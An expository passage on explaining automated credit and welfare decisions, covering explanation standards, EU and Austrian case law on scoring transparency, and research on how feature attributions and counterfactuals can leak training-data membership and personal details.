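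If the loan applicant counts as a user, a leaflet about the formula would reach level 1 and an answer to "why did you refuse me?" would reach level 3. For level 4, the lender could offer a web page where she changes three missed payments to one and sees the result. The levels are useful in contracts because a lender can require level 3 from its software company and check that the software meets it. But they mainly record which features exist, so a level 4 page could still steer her towards a more expensive loan or let a competitor work out the formula.

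ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard, is a taxonomy of the information people might need about an AI system. It covers the setting in which an organisation uses the system, the system itself, its models and its data. It gives the software company and the lender a common vocabulary, so that when the lender asks for "information about the data" to find out whose loans trained the model, the company doesn't send a description of the database software. The standard doesn't specify how much information any audience should receive.

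The most practical guide for writing to applicants is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. It distinguishes six types of explanation.

| Type | What the lender might tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Your three missed payments brought your score below 0.6 |
| Responsibility | The software company built the formula, we set the threshold, and this person can review your case |
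| Data | We used the income you gave us and a credit agency's record of your payments |
| Fairness | We compare wrong refusals across groups, and these are the results |
| Safety and performance | We check every month how often our predictions are wrong |
| Impact | We considered what a refusal does to people, and you can apply again at any time |

Each type of explanation can describe the lender's general process or a particular outcome. The guide predates the 2026 change in UK law, but the six types remain a good checklist because feature attributions and counterfactuals cover only the rationale. An applicant whose record includes the debts of someone with the same name gets more help from the data and responsibility explanations, where she can learn where the number came from and whom to call.

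In Bell and colleagues' playbook, a developer lists the people with an interest in the system, each one's goal, and then the question an explanation should answer before picking a technical method. The goals include checking that the system works, checking that it is fair, protecting privacy and being able to act on a decision.

Their example is a Portuguese system that predicts who will stay unemployed for more than a year. Job counsellors saw which facts had raised or lowered each person's risk score, and officials saw an audit for bias, but the developers had planned nothing for the unemployed people themselves. Someone who missed out on training because the system wrongly rated them low-risk had no explanation to dispute. The explanations also made the counsellors more confident but their decisions slightly worse. A developer who had followed the playbook would have noticed that the unemployed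 people were left out, but would have needed a separate test to notice that the counsellors' decisions had got worse.

Bell and colleagues want developers to take most of the responsibility for transparency, since they know the tools and can build them in most cheaply. That is right for the tools, but the lender has to explain why it chose 0.6 and whether its staff ever overrule the score, because the software company doesn't know. Both need to start early, as Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*. If the lender doesn't record which version of the formula it used for each application, it can't reconstruct a refusal later.

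### What legal experts wanted from explanations

State and colleagues tested whether the usual technical explanations would satisfy lawyers. Nine experts on the GDPR and automated decisions filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that had refused two customers. A model trained on German credit data had rated both high-risk, correctly in one case and wrongly in the other.

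Every expert saw a chart of which facts mattered most to the model overall, and two of three kinds of local explanation.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of the whole model (global SHAP) | 9 | Hard to understand and no help in contesting a refusal |
| Chart of one decision (local SHAP) | 8 | Divided on whether it would help a customer contest, but poor for checking whether the decision was lawful |
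| Examples of changes that would reverse the decision (DiCE) | 6 | A small majority thought it would help a customer contest, but it was inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
| A rule behind the decision and a rule for reversing it (LORE) | 4 | Divided on clarity, and too little about the reasons |

The experts preferred local explanations to the global chart. One suspected the chart was misleading because it seemed to suggest that customers could improve their chances by moving money from savings to a current account. The experts asked for the facts of the customer's own case, how much each had counted, and plain text instead of charts. Those who saw the counterfactual examples also wanted to know how the bank had chosen them.

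What they asked for did not noticeably change with whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. This makes sense, because when the bank refuses the customer, neither of them knows whether she would have repaid.

State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts tended to judge compliance by whether an explanation would help the customer exercise her rights, which is close to Weller's test of whether the audience gets better at something. None of the explanations did well at showing that a decision was lawful and fair, which requires a justification as well as an explanation.

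Nine people are too few to rank the methods, especially since only four saw LORE, and State and colleagues don't claim that the results hold for lawyers in general. The experts were guessing what an ordinary customer would understand, and no customers took part. In the questionnaire they saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers, though some did in the interviews. The scenario may have encouraged the questionnaire answers, because the experts were playing the bank's adviser and the researchers had assumed that the bank was explaining itself honestly and voluntarily.

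### The lender's documents

No single document would meet all these duties, and a long one written for everybody would make it hard for the applicant to find what they need. The lender can write several short documents from the same records. Each should have one named person responsible for it, because otherwise the lender, the agency and the software company can each pass a complaint to the next. Competitors see only what the public sees.

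| Audience | Question | Document | Test of success | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone about to apply | What will you look at, and does a computer decide? | One-page notice with the application form | Readers can name the facts that count and predict clear refusals | Head of lending |
| Refused applicant | Why did you refuse me, are your facts right, and what would change the answer? | Letter with the income and missed payments counted, their source, two or more counterfactuals and a reviewer's contact details | More people with errors in their files find them, without more hopeless appeals | Complaints manager |
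| Loan officer | Can I rely on this score? | Guide to the score and the cases it handles badly | Officers overrule wrong scores more often than right ones | Head of training |
| Software company | Where does the formula go wrong? | Regular report on defaults, corrected files and overruled scores | Engineers find planted faults sooner | The company's lead engineer |
| Auditor or regulator | Did you follow the law, and whom do you wrongly refuse? | Error profile, risk assessment, technical file and logs | An outsider can reproduce the 0.48 and the error rates | Chief risk officer |
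| The public | Should you decide this way at all? | Web page with the goal, the definition of fairness, the results and the date of the next review | A journalist can explain the system correctly, and objections get a reasoned answer | Chief executive |
| Earlier borrowers | Did you use my record? | Notice about the training data, and replies to individual requests | Borrowers get a correct answer that reveals nothing about anyone else | Head of data management |

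## When explaining one decision would reveal other people's data

The lender can tell an earlier borrower whether it used her record, and it doesn't have to mention anyone else to do so. It is harder for the lender to prove to a refused applicant that the explanation it gave her is true, because the proof may be in other people's files. Those files hold third-party data, meaning personal data about someone other than the person asking for the explanation.

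### Whose privacy is at stake

The applicant's own privacy is at risk if somebody else sees her explanation. Her landlord, for example, could learn a good deal from a letter listing three missed payments. The lender can mostly prevent this by checking her identity and sending the letter only to her. Joint applications are harder. If the lender refuses a couple because of the husband's debts, it can't fully explain the refusal to his wife without revealing them.

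The people whose records trained the model gain nothing when the applicant receives an explanation, and they won't know she has asked for one. Their records matter if she asks why a missed payment lowers her score by 0.1, but the lender can usually answer with totals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 earlier borrowers with no missed payments defaulted, compared with 300 of 1,000 borrowers with three. These figures support the lender's rule without showing who defaulted. She would need individual files only if she doubted the totals, for example because she suspected the lender had recorded late payers as defaulters.

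Totals are much less useful for checking whether the lender applied the same formula to everyone. For that check, somebody has to see other applicants' incomes and missed payments next to their scores. Records for a few dozen people may be enough, and they don't need to include names, but the other details may still identify those people. Some systems compare each new case directly with cases in their training data, so an honest explanation may amount to a description of a few earlier borrowers.

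### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

A phone company refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, a mobile contract costing 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found her not creditworthy enough, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had already given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic facts about her had counted equally. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more. But the score indicated very good credit, which left the phone company's refusal unexplained.

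A federal court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and the ruling became final, but the agency still told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought the agency had already said enough.

CK appealed to Vienna's administrative court, which had to specify what information the agency had to give her and appointed a university professor to advise it. In its questions to the EU court, it reported the professor's view that CK needed at least the facts about her that the agency had used, the formula, and the number assigned to each fact (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). She also needed the ranges, such as age bands, within which different facts get the same number. With all this, she could recalculate her own score.

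To check that the information was true, she would also need other people's scores. The professor asked for a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. The list had to cover at least 100 people, give the same details for each, and show who had received each score and when. Alternatively, the court could pick at least 25 cases for the agency to document. If the results raised doubts about the formula, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

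Such a list would reveal a lot about strangers, including which companies had checked their credit. But the professor had a good reason to ask for it, as the invented lender can illustrate. Suppose it tells the applicant that it calculated her score like this:

0.5 + 0.01 × 28 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.48

In fact, it starts everyone at 0.65 and takes off 0.15 if they live in her district:

0.65 + 0.01 × 28 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.15 = 0.48

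She can't detect the lie from her own file, because the real formula and the false one both give her 0.48. Comparing her file with that of someone in another district who has the same income and missed payments would reveal it, because the real formula gives that person 0.63, which is enough to get the loan.

### What the court required

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and, according to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

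The agency can't just send CK a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and easy to understand. It can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If the Vienna court finds that the score she saw was not the one that led to the refusal, the agency must also explain the difference.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, and it reveals nobody else's data. The invented lender could write that with one missed payment instead of three, the applicant would have scored 0.68. But both formulas above give that score, so the explanation wouldn't reveal the deduction for her district. A lender that left out a fact it had used would break the court's rule, but the applicant would have no way of knowing.

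The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The EU court didn't say that she must. It ruled that if the agency believes the information it owes her contains third-party data or trade secrets, it has to give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much she may see. A judge can let her see all or part of it if she needs it for an effective legal remedy.

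This weighing has to happen case by case, so the court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret.

### What happened next in Austria

CK's case went back to Vienna more than five years after she had won a final ruling over a 10-euro contract. Other people benefited sooner, because less than two weeks after the judgment Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the trade body for financial services firms in writing that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough. It said that explanations must deal with the individual case and that it could fine firms that failed to comply. datenschutz notizen (2025) explains that the rejected law stayed on the statute book, but authorities and courts may no longer apply it.

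In May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled on a complaint against a credit agency, rejecting the agency's claim of trade secrecy and ordering it to explain itself within four weeks. The agency had never given the court the material it wanted to protect, despite repeated requests, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025). It had also said that it held no specific scores for the person complaining, but the proceedings showed that it had sent other companies scores indicating "very good creditworthiness". The article doesn't name the agency, but the agency's merger date matches that of the one in CK's case.

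Under that ruling, a company can't rely on a secret it won't show to a judge. In September 2025, the data protection authority also ordered the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier to explain why a customer couldn't get a contract, according to the privacy group noyb (2025), which brought the complaint.

Austria's highest administrative court has since made the right harder to use. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) heard a case about a mail-order company that had looked up a man's credit score. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The lower court had thought this possibility was enough. The higher court disagreed, because nobody had established that the company had actually made a decision about the man, or that the score had largely determined it.

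German courts have also taken different approaches. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, held that an agency must explain which data affected a score and how heavily each counted, and that trade secrecy did not justify withholding this. Two months later, OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, took the preliminary view that the affected person must prove that an unlawful automated decision took place, reasoning that the agency can't see how its clients decide any better than she can. That is fair to the agency, but it requires her to prove something that only the client knows.

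On the same day as the mail-order ruling, the Austrian court decided that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not personal data. The man in that case had argued that the statistics related to him because the agency had linked them to his age and place of residence, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026). He therefore couldn't demand them as his own data, though the court left open whether the agency must disclose them as part of the scoring logic. If it must, privacy should not prevent disclosure, because the statistics don't reveal anyone's personal data.

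### What she can contest if only a judge sees the evidence

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the judgment, calls it a first step because consumers still have no right to get the withheld information directly. An applicant denied this information can still correct her own data, argue that her address shouldn't count, or point out, as CK did, that a good score doesn't explain a refusal. But she can't compare herself with other applicants, so she has to rely on the judge to find any difference in treatment.

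The judge may not know which files to check. Suppose the invented lender's secret deduction affects one applicant in 100, and the judge picks 25 files at random. There is about a 78% chance (0.99 to the power of 25) that none of them comes from the district, in which case the judge would confirm in good faith that the lender's explanation matched its records. With 100 random files, the chance of missing the deduction would still be about 37%.

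If the applicant could first tell the judge that she suspected her district counted against her, the judge could take half the files from that district and would find the deduction immediately. The judge could then tell her what the test covered and whether the scores matched, without revealing anything about the other applicants.

The Vienna court had asked what rights CK would keep if only a judge saw other people's data, including whether she should get a version of the data with codes instead of names. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not list these rights. A national court could therefore follow the judgment and still give her very little say in how it checks the evidence.

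### Drivers and the passengers who rate them

The explanation for an Uber driver's poor ratings consists of other people's opinions, whereas in the phone case other people's data would only have helped to check the explanation. British drivers asked an Amsterdam court to make Uber give them the ratings that individual passengers had left, not just an average. In March 2021, the court ordered Uber to hand over the individual ratings in anonymised form.

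A passenger's one-star rating of a driver is information about both people, by the same reasoning the EU court used in a 2017 case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam paper. The court held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data even though they are also information about the examiner.

Passengers have more reason than examiners to stay anonymous, because the driver may have dropped them at home. Removing their names does little to protect their anonymity if the rating shows the date and time of the trip. Uber could instead release ratings in monthly batches without dates, but then the driver could not tell which trips had gone wrong.

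A driver may be able to contest a suspension without knowing who gave him which rating. Suppose a platform suspends anyone whose average is below 4.8, and he has 188 five-star ratings and 12 one-star ratings, for an average of 4.76. He remembers a night when the app kept sending him to the wrong pick-up point and asks a reviewer to look at it. The reviewer finds that ten of the one-star ratings came from that night and excludes them. This raises his average to 4.96, so the platform lifts the suspension.

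This works because the driver knows what happened that night. It works less well when the complaint is about him personally. If a passenger says he was rude, he can hardly respond without knowing which trip she means, and once he knows that, he may well know who she is. The reviewer then has to decide whether the accusation is serious enough to justify telling him. If he could lose his job over it, he should usually get enough detail to answer it, even if the passenger loses some anonymity.

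### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists have no decision of their own to contest, so they usually have to rely on freedom of information laws. Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud, and investigated some of those with the highest scores. In 2023, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of the model after obtaining it and its training data.

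The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' opinions of them. The journalists could test it on invented people, changing one detail at a time to see how the score changed. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. No welfare recipient could have learned this from an explanation of their own score.

The model and the data pose different risks. Anyone with the model can test it on invented people without seeing a real person's file. The data helped show how common each combination of facts was, and so how many real people the model might treat badly. But they described people on benefits in great detail, and 315 facts can easily identify someone without a name. A city that wants to be open could therefore release the model more readily than the data, as long as the model doesn't reveal whose data it was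 trained on.

The people in Rotterdam's data also had more to gain than the strangers on the Austrian professor's list. The city had trained the model on records of people it had already investigated, many of whom might be on welfare and face investigation again, so they were among the most likely to benefit if the journalists exposed a flaw. That strengthens the case for letting somebody examine their records, but it doesn't show they would have agreed to let journalists do it.

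### Testing for discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group

An auditor can't calculate error rates for ethnic groups without knowing applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR bans the use of such data, along with data on religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The ban exists partly to prevent discrimination, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. A lender that never asks about ethnic origin may not know that its use of postcodes disadvantages an ethnic group.

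The lender could guess each applicant's group from their surname and address, but wrong guesses would hide part of the gap in wrongful refusals between the groups. In the earlier example, the lender wrongly refused 50 of 1,000 creditworthy people in group A and 150 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose the lender guesses correctly for 80% of each group, and that its wrong guesses are unrelated to who was refused.

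| | People actually in A | People actually in B | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed to be in A | 800 | 200 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 7% |
| Guessed to be in B | 200 | 800 | 10 + 120 = 130 | 13% |

The real gap is ten percentage points, but the auditor would measure only six. Guessing also doesn't avoid the privacy problem, because the lender now has a file that labels people by ethnic group, and a fifth of the labels are wrong.

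The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards, such as limiting who can see the data and deleting them once the bias is corrected. In the United States, mortgage lenders must generally collect applicants' race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination, but lenders generally may not ask for this information for most other consumer loans. This makes it easier to check for discrimination in mortgage lending than in car lending.

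Applicants can also decline to answer, as many did in New York's hiring audits. Someone from a persecuted group has good reason to refuse, even if the question is meant to protect them. The danger here comes mainly from collecting and keeping the data, because the results reveal little about any individual if the groups are large.

### Whether the law can have both privacy and explanation

In *Show Us the Data* (2020), published before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Grant and Wischik argued that the law promises both privacy and explanation, but "you cannot have both".

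Their argument starts from how machine learning works. Suppose a company predicts from people's incomes how much profit it will make from them. The computer fits a curve to the records of past customers and uses it to predict the profit from a new customer. The numbers that define the curve would mean little to that customer. The only sensible explanation, they argue, is that past customers with similar incomes brought in about that much profit, and a complete explanation might include those customers' records.

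Grant and Wischik accept that someone who only wants to know what to do differently can manage with a counterfactual or a rule of thumb. Someone who suspects discrimination and sues is unlikely to trust the company's explanations. She will demand proof of each one, then proof that the proof is complete, and eventually the training data itself.

Removing names from the company's records may not protect privacy, since researchers have identified people in film ratings that Netflix released without names. Even if it did, a claimant who believes the data contain a hidden bias will object to anything that obscures the data. Grant and Wischik compare this to an anonymous jury, where the defendant can't check a juror for prejudice without knowing who the juror is. Once the company has opened its records, someone whose data they contain may also sue it for breach of privacy.

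They see more promise in letting a judge examine the data privately, or in using a secure data room like the ones where investors inspect a company's secrets. But they doubt this would fully solve the problem, because the people in the records may not have agreed to it.

The EU court has since made private examination the rule when a company says an explanation contains other people's data. This examination doesn't require everyone's consent, because a court can order a company to disclose personal data to it when weighing the rights at stake. The law may be unable to provide both complete privacy and complete explanation, but it never guaranteed either without limits, and the court pointed out that data protection is not an absolute right.

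Grant and Wischik also overstate how often an explanation needs the training data. That data helps explain why the lender's formula takes off 0.1 for each missed payment, but it isn't needed to show that the formula did so, or that it counted three missed payments when two belonged to somebody else. Even a discrimination claim can often succeed without the training data, because an examiner can test the system's decisions directly.

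The comparison with juries is also a weaker objection than it seems. American courts that withhold jurors' names often still let lawyers question jurors about their opinions and experiences. Similarly, a claimant might learn what she needs from a record without knowing whose it is, although a detailed record may still identify the person it describes.

Their argument is strongest when the records themselves are wrong. Suppose the lender's staff used to mark late payers in group B as defaulters, but not those in group A. A model trained on these records would unfairly give group B lower scores. Error rates calculated from the same records could still look equal, because they would count B's late payers as people the lender was right to refuse. Discovering this would require comparing the payments with the labels in individual files. A judge or an expert could do that, which would limit the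 harm to the earlier borrowers' privacy. But the claimant would have to rely on a check she couldn't repeat, in a dispute that began because she didn't trust the lender.

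## How explanations leak personal data

A lender's explanation of a decision can disclose personal data even when it contains nobody's record. The lender may not notice this, whereas it knows whose data it is disclosing when it shows its files to a judge.

Suppose a stranger learns only that the invented lender refused someone. The score must have been below 0.6, but many combinations of income and missed payments would produce such a score, including an income under 10,000 euros with no missed payments and an income under 40,000 with three. If the stranger also learns how much each fact moved the score, they can rule out nearly all of these combinations. An explanation is useful because it describes how the model behaves around one person's case, and an attacker can use the same description to infer information the lender meant to keep private.

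### Added leakage

Attackers sometimes succeed without any explanation, so their success rate alone doesn't show how much harm the explanation did. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies published up to August 2026, compare each attacker with the same attacker minus the explanation:

added leakage = success with the explanation − success without it

The leakage that explanations add is the difference in an attacker's accuracy with and without them, when the attacker sees the same decisions, starts with the same knowledge and asks the same number of questions in both cases. For example, Ezzeddine and colleagues, whose work the review covers, tried to work out which brain-wave recordings had trained a model. Their accuracy was 58% without counterfactual explanations and 77% with them, so the explanations added 19 percentage points of leakage.

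Researchers often improve several parts of an attack at once, which makes it harder to tell how much the explanations helped. Liu and colleagues used explanations to attack image classifiers and did far better than earlier attackers. Only part of this improvement came from the explanations, because the attack still beat the older ones by a wide margin when they removed the explanations and kept their new way of querying the model.

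### Who asks, who is described and who attacks

Every attack involves someone who asks for the explanation, someone the explanation describes, and an attacker, but one person can have two of these roles. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and her landlord later finds the letter, she is both the person asking and the person described. If a colleague types her details into the lender's website to get an explanation, he is both the person asking and the attacker. The lender could stop the colleague by checking his identity, but this wouldn't stop the landlord, because the applicant requested the letter herself.

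Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways in which an explanation reaches an attacker.

| Path | How it could happen at the lender | Who asked | Whose data are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | The attacker enters an earlier borrower's details on a "what if" page | The attacker | The earlier borrower |
| The attacker works it out | The attacker submits many invented applications, sees only the decisions, and builds an explanation from them | Nobody | Earlier borrowers |
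| Somebody's explanation gets out | The applicant posts her attributions online, or a thief copies them from the lender | The applicant | The applicant |
| Access from inside | An engineer measures how much each past loan shaped the model | The engineer | Earlier borrowers |
| A published summary | The lender releases a simpler model that imitates its real one | Nobody | Earlier borrowers |

A lender could prevent some of these leaks by no longer giving explanations, but an attacker who sees enough decisions can still build their own.

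The published summary may be the most surprising danger, because a lender would release it to be open with the public. According to the review, Naretto and colleagues found that it can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does. The risk comes from publishing a working imitation of the model, which a web page giving the lender's goal and its error rates for large groups does not contain.

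### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a developer used a particular person's record to train a model. The attacker usually has the record already and learns only that it was in the training data. How much this matters depends on whose records the data contains. If a lender trained its model on everyone who ever borrowed from it, the attacker learns that the person once had a loan there, but if a hospital trained its model only on cancer patients, the attacker learns that the person had cancer.

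The attack works because models often behave differently on the records they were trained on. Training adjusts a model until it gives the right answers for those records, which tends to push the boundary between approval and refusal away from them. Gradients, a type of feature attribution, measure how much the output would move if each fact changed slightly. They are all close to zero far from the boundary, where small changes barely affect the output, and become larger and more varied near it.

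Suppose one person's attributions are 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, while another's are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. An attacker would guess that the training data included the first person's record, because those attributions are closer to zero.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this rule on six datasets. Half of the records they tested came from the model's training data, so an attacker guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

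| Data | What the model predicts | Correct on training records | Correct on new records | Did the attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Which of 100 groups a shopper belongs to | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas | Which of 100 procedures a hospital patient had | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Which of 100 things a picture shows | 97% | 29% | Not usefully |
| CIFAR-10 | Which of 10 things a picture shows | 93% | 53% | Not usefully |
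| Hospital | Whether a diabetic patient returns within 30 days | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 85% | 85% | No |

The models for shoppers and Texas patients were badly overfitted, meaning they performed much better on their training records than on new ones. The models for diabetic patients and incomes had learned general patterns, so they behaved the same on both and the attacker had no difference to detect. The image models were also overfitted, but their gradients varied so much from one image to the next that the difference between training images and new ones disappeared.

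The number of facts the model used about each person also mattered. In tests on artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between gradients and membership with up to about 100 facts, but a clear one with roughly 1,000 to 10,000. The invented lender's formula, with two facts and three numbers fitted to thousands of borrowers, would reveal almost nothing about any one of them, while five hundred decision trees that use two hundred facts could retain much more.

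Even where the attack worked, an attacker who already knew how wrong the model was about each person gained nothing by also seeing the explanation. If a service already reveals those errors, withholding explanations will protect hardly anyone.

### Explanations that looked safe

Shokri and colleagues could do no better than guessing when they used explanations from LIME or SmoothGrad to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. LIME fits a simpler model around one case, while SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of a case. The researchers suspected that these methods hide membership because both test the model on altered cases unlike its training data, so the explanations may reveal little about how it treats real ones. If a model has memorised a person's record, an explanation that gives no sign of this omits something important.

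Their evidence that LIME is safe was also weak. LIME is slow, so they tested it only on small models trained on 1,000 records each. On the shopping data, the gradient attack also failed at this size, so the LIME attack's failure there doesn't show that LIME is safer than gradients.

In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) have since found a way to use LIME, by measuring how far each person's record lay from the straight boundary that LIME's simpler model draws between outcomes. They needed only one explanation per person and succeeded in up to 95% of cases on standard research datasets.

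Their attacker does need about 30 records whose membership is already known, to learn where to set the cutoff between members and outsiders. The records also show which side of the cutoff members fall on, since in some datasets members lie closer to the boundary than outsiders do. Hamdache and colleagues suggest the records could come from a leak or from an organisation that contributed data to a shared model, but a stranger attacking the lender would probably have neither source.

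### Who is most exposed

Some explanations show people's training records directly, rather than only hinting at who was in the data. A method by Koh and Liang explains a decision by listing the training records that influenced it most. A lender using it would in effect tell an applicant, "We refused you mainly because of these five earlier borrowers."

Explanations that show influential training records can leak personal data even when an attacker asks about only one person. A person's training record often strongly influences the model's answer for that person, so an attacker who enters the record may get it back in the explanation, which would confirm that the developer used it.

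Shokri and colleagues tried this on models that were each trained on data from 2,000 people. They counted the people whose own records appeared among the five most influential.

| Group | Share of the data | Own record revealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital patients** | 100% | 63% |
| Children up to 10 | 0.2% | 100% |
| White patients | 75% | 62% |
| African American patients | 19% | 66% |
| Asian American patients | 0.6% | 70% |
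| **People in the income data** | 100% | 21% |
| Aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 1% |
| White people | 86% | 21% |
| Black people | 10% | 16% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 40% |

Members of small groups were often more exposed, probably because the model had few similar people to learn from, so it relied heavily on each one. Children were the most exposed, at 100%, but they made up only 0.2% of 2,000 people, or about four children per model, so that figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

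Being in a minority did not always increase the risk. Almost everyone under 20 in the income data earned less than $50,000, so the model could predict their incomes from their age without relying on any one record. Shokri and colleagues give a similar reason for the lower figure for Black people. The risk seems to depend on whether a person is unusual in a way that affects the prediction, so the people whom transparency is meant to protect from discrimination can have the least privacy.

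An attacker can also collect records without having any to start with. Shokri and colleagues recovered about 1,790 of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish by choosing each new question so that the records already found would have no influence on the answer. The same method recovered the records of under 5% of the people in the hospital and income data, but the researchers found many more by submitting each recovered record as a new question.

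### Distance to a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations can reveal whether a person's data was used to train a model, because they show how far that person is from a different outcome. Suppose two applicants have nearly the same file, but one is an earlier borrower whose default the lender used to train its decision trees. The model may predict default with more confidence for her than for the other applicant. She might then need 9,000 euros more income to be approved, while the other applicant would need only 5,000 more.

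Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested whether an attacker could use this difference. The attacker gets one counterfactual per person and never sees the model's score. To learn which distances are normal for outsiders, the attacker trains practice models on data from similar people and measures the distances in those models.

The researchers measured the attack's success in two ways. The first, AUC, is the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher membership score than a randomly chosen outsider. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The second is the share of members the attack finds at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of outsiders it wrongly labels as members. The rate is fixed because an attacker can find more members by accepting more false alarms. Researchers often set it at 1%, where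 guessing would find 1% of members.

| Data | How the counterfactuals were found | AUC | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | Generative model | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| Home equity credit | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| Home equity credit | Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| Income | Generative model | 0.507 | 1.34% |
| Income | Random search | 0.510 | 0.95% |
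| Income | Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.499 | 1.58% |
| Hospital readmission | Random search | 0.505 | 1.59% |
| Hospital readmission | Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.505 | 1.13% |

Most of these results are close to guessing, but an average can mislead. The random search on the credit data had an AUC of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet it found nearly four times as many members as guessing would. An attack can be useless against most people and still identify a few with some confidence.

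The attack's reliability also depends on what share of the people tested are members. If the best attack is used on 5,000 members and 5,000 outsiders, it flags about 257 members and 50 outsiders, so about five out of six people flagged are members. If only 100 of the 10,000 people are members, it flags about 5 members and 99 outsiders, so only about one in 20 people flagged is a member. Experiments usually test equal numbers of both, but someone who wants to know which residents of a town have borrowed from the lender faces something closer to the second case.

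In the best result, which came from the generative model, members were closer to their counterfactuals than outsiders were, the reverse of the expected pattern. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learns to produce realistic people from the training records, so its suggestions tend to resemble those records. An attacker who assumed that members are always farther away would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

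These tests favoured the attacker. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew how the lender had trained its model and found its counterfactuals, and gave the attacker 5,000 similar records for training the practice models. The credit model was a neural network with more than 20,000 weights trained on only 5,000 people, so it had ample capacity to memorise their records. But the attacks grew stronger on artificial data with many more facts per person, so the weak results for income may understate the risk for a lender that keeps a very detailed file on everyone.

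### Recovering a person's details from an attribution

Attributions can also reveal the facts they explain. Suppose the lender removes the applicant's name, income and payment record from her explanation and sends the rest to a contractor who checks the model for errors. All that remains is −0.12 for income and −0.20 for missed payments. Each number is a weight times the applicant's difference from the average, so a contractor who knows the weights and averages can reverse the calculation:

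fact = average + attribution ÷ weight

income: 40 + (−0.12 ÷ 0.01) = 40 − 12 = 28

missed payments: 1 + (−0.20 ÷ −0.1) = 1 + 2 = 3

The contractor now has her exact income and number of missed payments, although the lender thought it had removed them. The attack works whether or not she was in the training data, so protecting that data wouldn't help her.

*Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) tests this on models that have no single weight for each fact. A Shapley value, a common kind of attribution, averages the effect of adding a fact over every possible combination of the other facts. The attacker has somebody else's Shapley values and can submit data about invented people to the same service.

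An attacker who has records of similar people can send them to the service, collect their Shapley values, and train a second model to infer personal details from those values. With 100 queries, this attack recovered people's details with an average error of 10% of each detail's range. If incomes ran from 10,000 to 110,000 euros, an error of that size would be about 10,000 euros.

An attacker with no such records can make up random people, find those whose Shapley value for income is close to the target's, and average their incomes to estimate the target's income. This method recovered at least 30% of the facts, with an average error of 14%. The attacker could also tell which facts to give up on, because very different people had similar Shapley values for them.

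The facts that mattered most to the decision were the easiest to recover, so the most informative parts of the explanation also revealed the most personal data. If income decides nearly everything in the lender's model, a small difference in income clearly changes its attribution. The attribution for a fact the model ignores, such as shoe size, is always zero and reveals nothing about the applicant.

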